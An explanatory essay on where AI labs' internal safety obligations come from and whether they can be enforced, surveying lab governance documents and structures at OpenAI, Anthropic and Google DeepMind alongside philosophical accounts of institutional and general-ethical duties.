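# Where AI labs' internal safety obligations come from, and whether they can be enforced

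## What AI labs' internal safety obligations are and where they are written

AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have written many safety rules for themselves. An internal safety obligation is a safety duty that a lab recognises in its own rules, or that others think it owes because of what it is, independently of any specific statute. Labs write these duties into mission statements, charters of principles, certificates of incorporation, safety frameworks and joint pledges. Lawyers, philosophers and campaigners disagree about what makes these rules binding and who can hold a lab to them.

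In a simple hypothetical case, a lab has published a safety framework, a document on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Tests show that its new model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Those safeguards need another three months of work, and a rival is about to release a comparable model. People disagree about why the lab must wait and who can make it wait.

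On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework calls for safeguards on a Critical model during development as well as before release, according to excerpts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI has to follow this rule but can also change it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was already rewriting the framework two weeks before the Astra announcement.

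### The documents

The table runs roughly from the general to the specific, with joint pledges at the end because a lab does not write them alone.

| Document | Who writes it | Who can change it | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission statement | Founders or management | Management | The public, staff, recruits |
| Charter of principles | Management | Management | Staff and the public |
| Certificate of incorporation | Founders and their lawyers, who file it with the state | Directors and shareholders, by vote | Directors, shareholders, courts |
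| Safety framework | The lab | The lab | The public, governments, the lab's own staff |
| Joint pledge | Governments and companies | The parties together, though any company can walk away | Governments, other signatories, the public |

A lab's mission statement is its short public account of what it exists to do. Its stated purpose is the one in its legal documents, and the two can differ. Anthropic describes its mission as ensuring a safe transition through transformative AI. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the purpose in its certificate of incorporation is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Management can quickly reword a mission statement on a web page, but changing the certificate takes a formal amendment. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company made such an amendment at the close of its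 Series C funding round, creating a new class of shares for an outside trust.

Charters of principles fall between the two. OpenAI published its Charter and Google its AI Principles in 2018. These documents are more detailed than a mission statement, but management can still revise them without anyone else's approval. Google did so in February 2025, when it dropped a pledge not to pursue AI for weapons.

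Safety frameworks are much more concrete. They describe specific dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and what the lab will do when a model develops them. They are also easy to revise. All twelve frameworks that METR compared include provisions for updates, and Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, according to the list in METR's *Published company policies*. A lab's most detailed promises about a given model therefore tend to be in a document it can rewrite, while its certificate, which is harder to amend, contains almost nothing about any given model. Regulators have recently joined the audience for frameworks because California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large developers to publish one and comply with it.

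A joint pledge is not law, but no single lab can edit its text because other parties have signed it too. In September 2026, executives from Nvidia, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary safety pledge after meeting President Trump at the White House. Trump called the pledge "morally binding", according to Axadle's *OpenAI Fires Three Staffers Over Mishandling of Sensitive Information*.

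### The legal forms of three labs

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a public benefit named in the certificate of incorporation. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to show how this differs from an ordinary corporation in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Musk offered so much more than Twitter's advisers thought it was worth that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation might have had to consider more than the price. However, the form does not rank the interests that directors must balance, and experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic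 has wide leeway in how it measures whether it is benefiting society.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In an October 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation with the same mission. At that time the Foundation held 26% of the company's shares, slightly less than Microsoft's roughly 27%. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation controls the company through special voting rights that let it appoint every company director and replace them at any time. The Foundation also houses the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices at both organizations. *November update*, from the campaign Not For Private Gain, interprets the restructuring terms as giving the Foundation power to halt the release of a model. However, all but two of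 the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical campaign page. One of the two is the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026 and serves on the safety committee (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*).

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation with no nonprofit above it. Its founders added the Long-Term Benefit Trust to this basic form, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The Trust has five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and sitting trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. It holds a single Class T share, which carries no right to profits but lets it elect four of the seven directors, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn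 valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported when the company listed on the Nasdaq that November. The seven co-founders hold another special share, Class F, with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors, so public investors cannot outvote either group.

It is unclear how much control the Trust's majority gives it. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out that the Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and has to work through the directors it elects. For one of the Trust's four seats, the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, must consent before anyone takes or loses the seat, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting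 the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014 and merged it with its Google Brain team in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Google's parent, Alphabet, is a conventional listed corporation. Its directors have no public benefit purpose to balance against shareholders' returns, and no foundation or trust appoints them. They may still spend heavily on safety, because company law gives directors wide discretion. But Google DeepMind's written safety duties are in Google's AI Principles, its own Frontier Safety Framework and the joint pledges Google has signed, which all carry less legal weight than a certificate of incorporation. An earlier public commitment, the motto "Don't Be Evil", appeared prominently in the prospectus for Google's 2004 share offering, but ABC News noted that it was not legally binding.

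### From one safety framework to twelve

METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year. In October, the British government encouraged labs to publish their safety policies before the summit it was about to host, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

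That same month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul that Britain and South Korea co-hosted. The British government published the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the American signatories, Cohere and Mistral AI under Europe, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute under the Middle East, and Naver, Samsung and Zhipu AI under Asia.

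AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI governance documents, summarizes the text as three outcomes. Signatories commit to identify and manage the risks of their most capable models, to be accountable for doing so, and to be open about their approach with outsiders, including governments. The first outcome is the most demanding. Each company agrees to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risk below them. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in February 2025.

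The Seoul commitments let each company choose its own thresholds. In the opening case, the lab's promise to have a rule about waiting therefore comes from those commitments, but the rule itself is in the lab's framework.

Four more companies have joined since, which makes twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in a copy from December 2025, accounts for all of them. Twelve had published a framework:

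- Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia
- Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere

Six companies had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two, IBM and Samsung, are harder to classify. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices but had not written a framework for severe risks. Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and counting it brings the number of companies with a published framework to thirteen.

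Twelve is the better count of companies with safety frameworks, though it is a year old and may now be too low. In 2026, outside reviewers mainly recorded changes to existing frameworks. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), part of a periodic grading of AI companies by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all already among the twelve, had published or updated fuller versions as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. The twelve frameworks also differ greatly in content. By METR's comparison, nine set capability thresholds and only eight include conditions for halting development.

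### Source, content and enforcement

Arguments about these documents often fail to separate the source, content and enforcement of a duty. The source is what makes it a duty, the content is what the lab has to do, and enforcement concerns who can make the lab do it and how.

When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged that the company would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported the message. A public promise creates an obligation to keep it, so someone may be quite sure where this duty comes from and still not know how much confidence is enough or who judges.

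Anthropic could define what a safety obligation requires by writing that it will not release a model until a named safeguard has passed a named test. An engineer could follow that rule without any opinion on why it binds the company or what would happen if the company broke it.

Enforcement is also possible without answering either of the other questions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally remove the directors it elects, and the summary on the cover of the Anthropic filing does not make this power depend on a breach of duty. If the trustees thought a release was reckless, they could replace directors without deciding whether those directors had broken a promise, betrayed the company's purpose or merely shown poor judgement.

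Both critics and defenders of AI labs argue badly when they confuse where an obligation comes from, what it requires, and whether it can be enforced. People have many obligations that no court would enforce, so a critic cannot conclude that a lab owes nothing just because nobody can sue over its safety framework. Nor does a lab's public benefit purpose prove that it will hold back a dangerous model, as a defender might claim, because a purpose as broad as benefiting humanity does not settle what to do about a particular release. The Future of Life Institute's complaint that frameworks have "weak teeth" covers two separate faults. Missing quantitative thresholds are a gap in content, while missing independent audits and unclear decision authority are gaps in enforcement, and fixing one fault would not fix the other.

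A safety commitment can be enforced only if someone can tell when a lab has broken it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. Even a precise framework backed by a regulator would leave open why the lab ought to follow it, and that question matters most where the framework doesn't cover a situation or the lab is free to change it.

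Four competing views of where these obligations come from each give the lab in the opening case a different reason to wait. On the first view, the duty comes from the lab's own purpose, because a company that exists to make advanced AI go well fails at its work if it releases a model it cannot make safe. On the second, the duty comes from general ethics, because nobody, whatever their mission, may expose other people to unreasonable risk. On the third, the lab must wait because it publicly committed to waiting, and governments, customers and staff are entitled to rely on its word. On the fourth, an organisation's morality lies in its structure, so the lab has a real duty to wait only to the extent that its votes, offices and procedures can produce a decision to wait and carry it out.

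## The view that safety duties come from the lab's own purpose

On the purpose view, an AI lab's safety duties come from what the lab was set up to do. An organisation's purpose justifies its roles and rules, and gives the people in those roles a reason to use their discretion one way rather than another. For example, a hospital pharmacist checks a dose before it leaves the dispensary because the hospital exists to make patients better. A pharmacist who skipped the check would be bad at the job even if nobody came to harm. Similarly, a lab founded to make advanced AI go well has a duty to be safe as part of doing its job.

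This view explains why a lab might have duties that its framework leaves out, since the lab can still use its purpose as a guide where the written rules stop. It also makes safety part of the lab's ambition. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, reasoned this way in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026). They wrote that AI should empower people and leave them in control of the future, and they gave this belief as their reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

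Whether this view holds depends on which kind of purpose creates the duties. A lab's declared purpose is the one it has adopted or announced, while its justifying purpose is the one that would make its existence a good thing. If duties come from the declared purpose, a lab can choose its duties through the purpose it declares. If they come from the justifying purpose, someone has to work out what that purpose is, and the lab's mission statement doesn't settle it.

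### Three accounts of an institution's purpose

In *Leadership in Administration* (1957), the American sociologist Philip Selznick argued that a leader has to do more than run an organisation efficiently. The leader decides what the organisation is for and which values it stands for, then builds that purpose into its structure and habits. Over time the organisation develops a "distinctive competence", something it is especially fitted to do, and this becomes its identity. *An ‘Institution-First’ Conception of Public Integrity* (2021), by the philosopher Nikolas Kirby, summarises Selznick as holding that an institution has integrity when its members' attitudes, its decisions and its forms are all organised around that competence. Selznick regarded this integrity as valuable in itself.

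Selznick's argument gives a lab a safety duty if the lab has built itself around careful development, for example by recruiting people who worry about severe risks, giving its testers a say over releases and holding models back. If such a lab rushed out a dangerous model, its leaders would damage what makes it distinctive and so fail at their main task.

So the purpose that counts for Selznick is the one an organisation has come to embody. Leaders declare it first, but if nobody builds it into the lab's work, there is little integrity to protect. Awkwardly, a lab that put safety in its mission and then hired no testers would seem to owe less than a lab that took the same mission seriously. Selznick's best reply is probably that the negligent lab's leaders had already failed, because it was their job to make the lab embody its purpose.

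The philosopher Seumas Miller defines institutions by the collective goods that people produce by acting together in organisations. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions*, he complained that philosophers such as John Rawls had worked out principles of justice for institutions without a developed theory of their "nature and point". Miller (2014), in *Joint actions, social institutions and collective goods*, gave the examples of police organisations, which provide security, universities, which provide education, and businesses operating in markets, which provide material well-being. These goods can consist in fulfilling moral rights that many people hold. Miller (2003), in *Institutions, Collective Goods and Moral Rights*, argued that an institution's participants have moral rights to the good it exists to provide. These rights belong to individuals, who hold them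 jointly.

A lab's justifying purpose is the good that makes labs worth having, whatever its leaders say their goal is. A police force would still owe people security if its chief announced that its mission was to maximise income from fines. Similarly, an AI lab would owe that good even if its founders had only ever written about market share.

This view is hard to apply to a lab. If a lab is simply a business, the good it owes is material well-being, and a model that helps criminals shut down power stations damages that. But useful products add to material well-being, and so does releasing them early, so the lab would still have to weigh these benefits against the harm. It is also unclear who holds the rights. Someone who loses electricity after an AI-assisted attack may never have dealt with the lab, and would count as a participant only if everyone living in a market economy does.

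Businesses may not share a purpose. *Grounding the Language Games of Business Purpose*, by Friedland, Myrseth and Balkin, discusses an exercise in which people complete the sentence "Law is to justice, as medicine is to health, as business is to ______". People hesitate, then offer profit or wealth, and after that their answers vary. Friedland and his co-authors think "business" is like "game", a word that covers many activities with overlapping similarities but no common core. They point out that lotteries and betting platforms are businesses, even though their customers compete for one another's money and the activity may create little collective value. Miller could answer that he is describing what justifies a business, so a firm that provides no collective good is a defective business rather than a counterexample. He would still have to say which good an AI lab provides, and labs resemble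 research institutes and arms manufacturers as well as ordinary firms.

Kirby returns to declared purposes but puts limits on them. He wrote about what would make public institutions worthy of trust. He treats a purpose as a policy, set through the institution's own procedures, that fixes the end its other policies should serve. He argues that an institution, unlike a person, needs an overall purpose to have integrity. Its members apply different rules, interpret them differently and compete for the same resources, and only a relatively clear common purpose can reliably settle those conflicts. In a lab, the product team may read a test result as just below a capability threshold while the safety team reads it as just above. Both readings may fit the wording, so the teams need to ask what the threshold is for.

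*‘Public Institutional Integrity’ Defined* (2018), Kirby's definition from Oxford's school of government, describes a public institution's integrity as a robust disposition to pursue its purpose efficiently, within the limits of legitimacy and consistently with its commitments. "Robust" means that the disposition survives changes in circumstances. According to Kirby, an institution that is vulnerable to conflicts of interest therefore lacks integrity even if no conflict has arisen. By the same reasoning, a lab that would drop its safeguards as soon as a rival caught up lacks integrity even while it is ahead.

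Kirby also ranks the parts of his definition, placing legitimacy above commitments and commitments to other parties above purpose. He argues that an institution should bear the consequences when its promises clash with its purpose, because it can check whether the two fit and outsiders usually can't. Under this ranking, a lab that had promised a safeguard could not drop it with the convenient excuse that its mission required it to stay ahead.

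Kirby's account comes to individual duties last, because they depend on what the institution needs. He imagines a tax official who believes, correctly, that her minister's policy is unjust. Without breaking any rule, she could slow the policy down or let a colleague's mistake undermine it. Kirby thinks she would be a poor official if she did, even though the public would gain, because her role is to support her own institution's integrity. The same reasoning counts against an engineer at a safety-minded lab who follows every rule but skimps on a dangerous-capability test because the release date is close.

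### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI derived an unusually specific duty from a very broad purpose. The Charter covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements but suggested a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

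The reasoning runs in five steps. The fourth is implicit in the Charter, and OpenAI states the others.

1. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.
2. OpenAI will also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helps others achieve this outcome.
3. Late in development, competition could become a race that leaves no time for adequate safety precautions.
4. Once a careful project is close to success, competing with it feeds the race, while helping it makes a good outcome more likely.
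5. So OpenAI should stop competing with that project and help it.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. OpenAI's mission is an outcome for humanity, so it doesn't matter to the mission which company builds the system. If the mission had been for OpenAI to build beneficial AGI itself, stepping aside would have meant giving up on it. OpenAI's articles of incorporation also support the argument. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes them as contrasting the company's purpose with "the private gain of any person", so revenue lost by stepping aside would not count as a reason to carry on.

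The third and fourth steps are factual claims, and someone who shares OpenAI's mission could reject them. In their November 2026 post, Altman and Brockman credited competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. They also wrote that they favoured "a competitive AI ecosystem in which many companies can succeed", as quoted in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. If concentrated power is the greater danger, putting OpenAI's staff and computers behind the leading project might make things worse, and the same mission would support a duty to keep competing. The Charter already gave grounds for both duties, since a few lines below the assistance clause OpenAI reasoned that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective at addressing AGI's impact on society. A lab's purpose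 therefore gives it a definite duty only when combined with judgments about the facts, which in practice the lab's own management usually makes.

The clause formally remains in place. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California both included the Charter in their terms. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the company's use of the Charter's principles among the commitments Delaware obtained as a condition of not objecting. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the new company will publish the Charter, which describes the principles it will use to carry out the mission. Neither document specifically mentions the assistance clause, but the campaigners at Not For Private Gain consider it preserved with the rest of the Charter.

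Under California's memorandum with OpenAI, the company needs the nonprofit's written approval to amend the mission in its certificate of incorporation, and the nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents. The memorandum has no similar rule for rewording the Charter.

OpenAI has since published principles that leave the clause out. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April 2026, lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Altman kept the mission but mentioned neither the Charter nor stepping aside. The closest he came was to say he expected that OpenAI would sometimes need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Collaborating for a period would require much less of OpenAI than giving up the race.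 Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but this goes further than Altman, who did not withdraw the Charter. It was still on OpenAI's website, clause included, on 24 June 2026. That September, Not For Private Gain (2026) urged the company to use its first annual report on the mission to confirm that it remained committed to the clause and to explain what it had done to prepare.

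The clause's legal and public status matters less to the purpose view than it might seem. If the five steps are sound, OpenAI owed this help before the clause existed and would still owe it if the clause were deleted, because the mission has stayed the same. If they are unsound, OpenAI may still be bound, but only by its promise.

### Bad purposes and rewritten ones

Founders could set up a lab to build cyberweapons for any government that pays, and its staff could pursue that purpose consistently. If declaring a purpose were enough to create duties, the staff would have a duty to build the weapons well. Kirby raises this objection to Selznick, whose account doesn't require an institution's activities to be permissible. Miller can reply that arming any government that pays isn't a collective good. Kirby's own answer is that a purpose creates duties only if it is legitimate.

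Kirby's answer is hard to apply to companies. He ties legitimacy to a right to rule. A public library has no such right, but it gets its budget and building from a local authority that does. By analogy, a private lab gets its powers from company law and acts legitimately while it stays within them. That limit is very loose, since a reckless release may be well within those powers. Kirby treats legitimacy as a moral standard as well as a legal one (he thinks a law permitting torture would probably be illegitimate), so he could set a tighter limit for companies. But then a moral rule from outside the lab's purpose forbids the cyberweapons. Miller has a similar problem, because he needs an independent way to tell which goods people have a right to.

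The more practical worry is that a lab can rewrite its purpose. Suppose the lab in the opening case changes its purpose from "making advanced AI safe" to "making advanced AI widely available" a week before its rival's release. If its duty to wait came from its declared purpose, that duty seems to have disappeared. Labs do change their wording. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement.

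Miller has the simplest reply, because amending the lab's documents doesn't change the good that justifies having labs. Selznick can say that new words don't change the lab's embodied character, but this reply fails if managers change the lab gradually, starting with the mission, then the hiring, then the release process. After a few years the old character would be gone, and so would the duty that depended on it. Selznick could call this a loss of integrity while it was happening, but Kirby doubts that Selznick can explain how any institution changes its purpose and keeps its integrity, as institutions surely sometimes do. Kirby also thinks that most institutions' purposes are too vague and disputed for anyone to identify the "true" one that Selznick's account needs.

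Kirby allows an institution to rewrite its purpose only if it follows its own procedures for doing so and keeps its commitments to others. The procedural condition is a serious obstacle where outsiders have a role, as the attorney general does at OpenAI, but a formality where the founders hold all the votes. The condition about commitments is stronger, because a lab that had promised the safeguard would still have to provide it under the new purpose, although the duty would then come from the promise rather than from the lab's purpose.

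Kirby can also charge a lab with what he calls institutional capture, which happens when the authority that sets an institution's purpose is corrupted and changes the purpose to serve private ends. This fits a lab whose directors rewrite a mission of benefiting humanity because investors want faster growth. The charge has little force against a lab that never claimed a public purpose, because private gain is a normal aim for an ordinary company.

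### Two labs that differ only in their missions

Two hypothetical labs, Alder and Birch, have the same staff, computers, model and test results. Neither has published a safety framework or made any promises. Alder's purpose, according to its certificate of incorporation, is to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, while Birch's is to sell the most capable models at the lowest price. Both find that their model can plan and carry out an attack on a power grid, and both could release it tomorrow.

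If safety duties come from a lab's declared purpose, Alder betrays its purpose by releasing the model, while Birch betrays its own by holding the model back. Kirby's example of the tax official implies that an Alder engineer who quietly slowed the release would be supporting her institution, whereas a Birch engineer who did the same would be letting hers down, unless the release was illegitimate. Yet a patient whose ventilator fails in the blackout has the same complaint against either company, and Birch could hardly defend itself by saying that it had never claimed to care about safety.

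Defenders of the purpose view can handle the case of Birch by appealing to justifying purposes instead. Both labs are the same kind of institution, so they owe the same good, and the patient has an equally strong complaint against each. But this makes Alder's mission irrelevant, and the view loses its most natural application. If a duty to assist a safer rival follows from what AI labs are for, Birch owes it as much as Alder does, and if it doesn't, Alder's founders could not create it by writing a mission.

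A more modest version of this view fits the two labs better. Both owe some minimum of care whatever their purpose, and Alder's declared purpose adds further duties. When a careful competitor is about to succeed, Alder has a reason that Birch lacks to stop competing and help. Alder also has a reason to pay for research that protects people from other companies' models, and its managers have a reason to promote the engineer who found the problem. These extra duties are substantial, but they don't explain why Birch must not release a model that can shut down a power grid.

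Even on the modest version, founders who want fewer duties should adopt a mission like Birch's, which doesn't mention humanity. That seems a perverse reward for caring less. But a public-spirited mission attracts staff, donors and trust that a company like Birch would have to do without, so it does not seem unfair to hold a lab to that mission. Altman appealed to that trust in 2017, when he said OpenAI was a nonprofit because it wanted to be accountable only to "humanity as a whole".

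OpenAI extends the most basic duty to labs that don't share its mission. According to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the company wrote in the November 2026 post that it would rather not build superintelligence than lose human control, and that all frontier labs should be ready to promise the same. Birch is one of those labs, so OpenAI needs a reason that applies to Birch too.

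## The view that safety duties come from general ethics

On the general-ethics view, Birch must hold back its model for the same reason a driver must stop at a pedestrian crossing. A driver owes pedestrians care because her car could kill them, whether she is delivering medicine or driving for fun, and whether or not her employer has a policy on crossings. Everyone owes this duty to everyone else, and it applies to a lab when its work could seriously hurt people.

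The view is most persuasive when the people at risk have no say. A company that buys Birch's model can read the terms, consider the price and decline. The ventilator patient may never have heard of Birch, has no way to defend the power grid, and gains little or nothing from the sale. The argument on her behalf has three premises:

1. Nobody may expose other people to an unreasonable risk of serious harm without their consent.
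2. By releasing the model now, Birch would expose everyone who depends on the grid to a serious risk that they haven't agreed to.
3. That risk is unreasonable, because Birch could greatly reduce it by finishing its safeguards first.

Birch must therefore wait. None of the premises involves Birch's purpose, so rewriting that purpose would not change the conclusion. The same reasoning applies to Alder. California has similarly claimed that AI labs bear the same responsibility as any business.

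### Duties that come with a job

In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the American philosopher A. John Simmons denied that the duties that come with a job have any moral force of their own. His view challenges anyone who cites such duties to argue that institutions create safety duties. Simmons was asking whether citizens have a moral duty to support their country's institutions, so he had to work out what follows from merely holding a position. He separated natural duties, such as helping people in need and not harming them, which bind everyone regardless of status or past actions, from positional duties, which are the tasks attached to an office or role.

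Simmons called the existence of a positional duty a "morally neutral fact". The manager of the New York Yankees has a positional duty to hand in the team's lineup card, and a Gestapo leader had a positional duty to help exterminate Jews. Both duties come from the job in the same way, so if a job alone could make a task morally required, the Gestapo leader would have been morally required to help with the extermination.

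Simmons considered two cases that seem to count against his view. In the first, a president who badly neglects the duties of office deserves moral criticism. But if Congress could force anyone to be president, and you were picked and failed through exhaustion and confusion, you would not deserve the same blame. The ordinary president's fault must therefore lie in breaking a commitment he freely made. In the second, an army medic leaves a tent full of wounded soldiers to spend the afternoon in a bar. He has done wrong even if the army conscripted him. Simmons explains this by saying that anyone in that tent would have had a duty to help the wounded, although the medic's training makes him better at it.

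A Birch engineer who skips a grid-attack test may be at fault both for breaking the agreement she made when she took the job and for endangering strangers. The danger to strangers would give her a reason to speak up even if she worked in sales and had discovered the problem by accident.

The philosopher Michael Hardimon thinks this view leaves something out. He holds that a role's function determines what its holder must do, and that the duty's moral force comes from the role itself. In *External Justifications and Institutional Roles* (2000), Simmons says Hardimon's target is the simple view that people have only the institutional duties they have freely promised or contracted to perform, and he defends a more careful version of that view. Simmons's case is weakest for families, since many people think a daughter owes her parents something that she never agreed to and that strangers don't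 owe them. His case is stronger for labs, because people choose to join them.

Simmons also limits what the general-ethics view can claim. He held that a duty is a good reason to act, but one that other reasons can outweigh. Birch's duty to the patient therefore does not by itself prove that Birch ought to wait, all things considered. Even if Birch had a sufficient reason to release early, the outweighed duty would still matter, and Birch might owe grid operators a warning and some help with their defences.

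### What a role cannot permit

A mission might excuse a lab from the basic duty even if it can't create that duty. Lawyers, soldiers and business managers claim that their roles allow them to do things that would otherwise be wrong. In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Applbaum (2000) concluded that institutions and roles ordinarily "cannot mint moral permissions" of this kind.

Applbaum imagined a society called Badland, where everyone acts selfishly. They sell one another worthless paintings and dump toxic waste near one another's homes. People in neighbouring Roland do the same things, but each acts as a trustee for someone else. They are proud of how faithfully they serve their clients, although their victims are no better off than Badland's. Applbaum argues that a promise to wrong a third party has no moral force, whether the person promising is a contract killer or a "contract liar". A lab's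 chief executive is in a similar position if she defends a reckless release by saying she did it for the shareholders. Saying she did it for humanity would be no better, unless it gave the people in danger a reason to accept the danger.

Applbaum thinks, roughly, that someone who harms others must be able to give each person burdened a reason she would accept if she were reasonable. Showing that the total benefits exceed the total burdens is not usually enough.

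The test matters for the lab in the opening case, whose rival is about to release a comparable model. The lab might argue that the patient will face the danger anyway. Applbaum discusses this argument using the case of a campaign strategist who smears an opponent, and distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. "If I don't, someone else will" may be true but justifies little. "If I don't, someone else will do something even worse" would justify much more, but he thinks it generally isn't true. To make the second claim, the lab would have to show that its release leaves the patient safer, perhaps because customers would choose its model over a more dangerous one. If the rival releases its model anyway and keeps its customers, the lab's release just gives attackers a second model to choose from.

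Applbaum also rejects the defence that each competitor may concentrate on winning because competition produces good results overall. He writes, "Invisible hands don't violate people—people violate people." A government may be right to allow a competitive market in AI models even if some releases in that market are wrong.

Applbaum's argument doesn't transfer perfectly to AI labs. He was mainly concerned with deception, coercion and violence, which are intentional. Birch doesn't want a blackout, and an attacker would have to cause it. Ordinary morality is more lenient about unintended risks, since otherwise it would forbid driving. Applbaum's argument therefore helps to show that Birch's role doesn't excuse imposing an unreasonable risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is unreasonable.

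Hamish Russell, at the University of Western Australia, is more willing to let roles change what is permissible. He argues that a role filters its holder's reasons, so that the holder may, or must, act on a narrower range of considerations. On this view, a product manager could perhaps ignore that a cheap new model will bankrupt a rival. A defender of Birch would still have to explain why the role also filters out the patient's safety, which is much harder to justify.

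### Norms for every business

Competition regularly hurts people, so a general ethical theory has to explain why bankrupting a rival can be fair when endangering a patient isn't. Business ethicists offer two useful explanations.

In *Ties That Bind* (1999), Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee asked what rules for economic life people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in it. They thought these people would give industries and companies considerable freedom to write their own norms. But these norms would be binding only if members of the community consented to them and were free to leave, and if the norms were compatible with "hypernorms," principles so basic that they apply to every business.

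Donaldson and Dunfee let a community's own norms govern its dealings only where those dealings don't significantly harm outsiders. Suppose the leading labs all accept that a company may release a dangerous model once a rival has done so. Their staff may sincerely agree with this norm, but the release could harm people who depend on the power grid, who never joined the labs' community and can't leave it. The labs' agreement therefore would not settle whether the release is permissible.

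This approach does not depend on what business is for. Donaldson later took up that question with a co-author, Walsh, and according to Friedland and colleagues they defined the purpose of business as "optimized collective value". A hypernorm against endangering life would bind a lab even if that definition failed. However, Donaldson and Dunfee gave no complete list of hypernorms. They looked for wide agreement among religions, cultures and philosophies, which are unlikely to agree on what probability of a blackout is acceptable.

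Joseph Heath bases the duties of business on market efficiency. According to a review of his book *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks society lets firms pursue profit because competitive markets, under the right conditions, are Pareto-efficient, meaning nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Those conditions often fail, for example when a firm imposes costs on outsiders or knows something important that its customers don't. Heath argues that firms must not profit from such market failures, because doing so "undermines the social benefits that justify the profit orientation".

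For example, suppose Birch would earn an extra $60 million by releasing its model three months early, but the early release would cause $200 million of expected blackout damage to people who are neither its customers nor its investors. Birch can offer the lowest price partly because these people bear this cost. On Heath's account, Birch shouldn't pursue the $60 million, because it wouldn't be a reward for making a better product. His other rules also apply to labs. Firms should reduce gaps between what they and their customers know, which counts against hiding a bad test result. They also shouldn't oppose regulation meant to correct market failures.

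Heath doesn't ask firms to treat competitors as they would like to be treated themselves. A footballer needn't consider the other team's feelings before a winning kick, and a petrol station needn't worry about undercutting the one across the street. The bankrupt rival therefore has no complaint if it lost in fair competition, but the patient does, because she wasn't competing.

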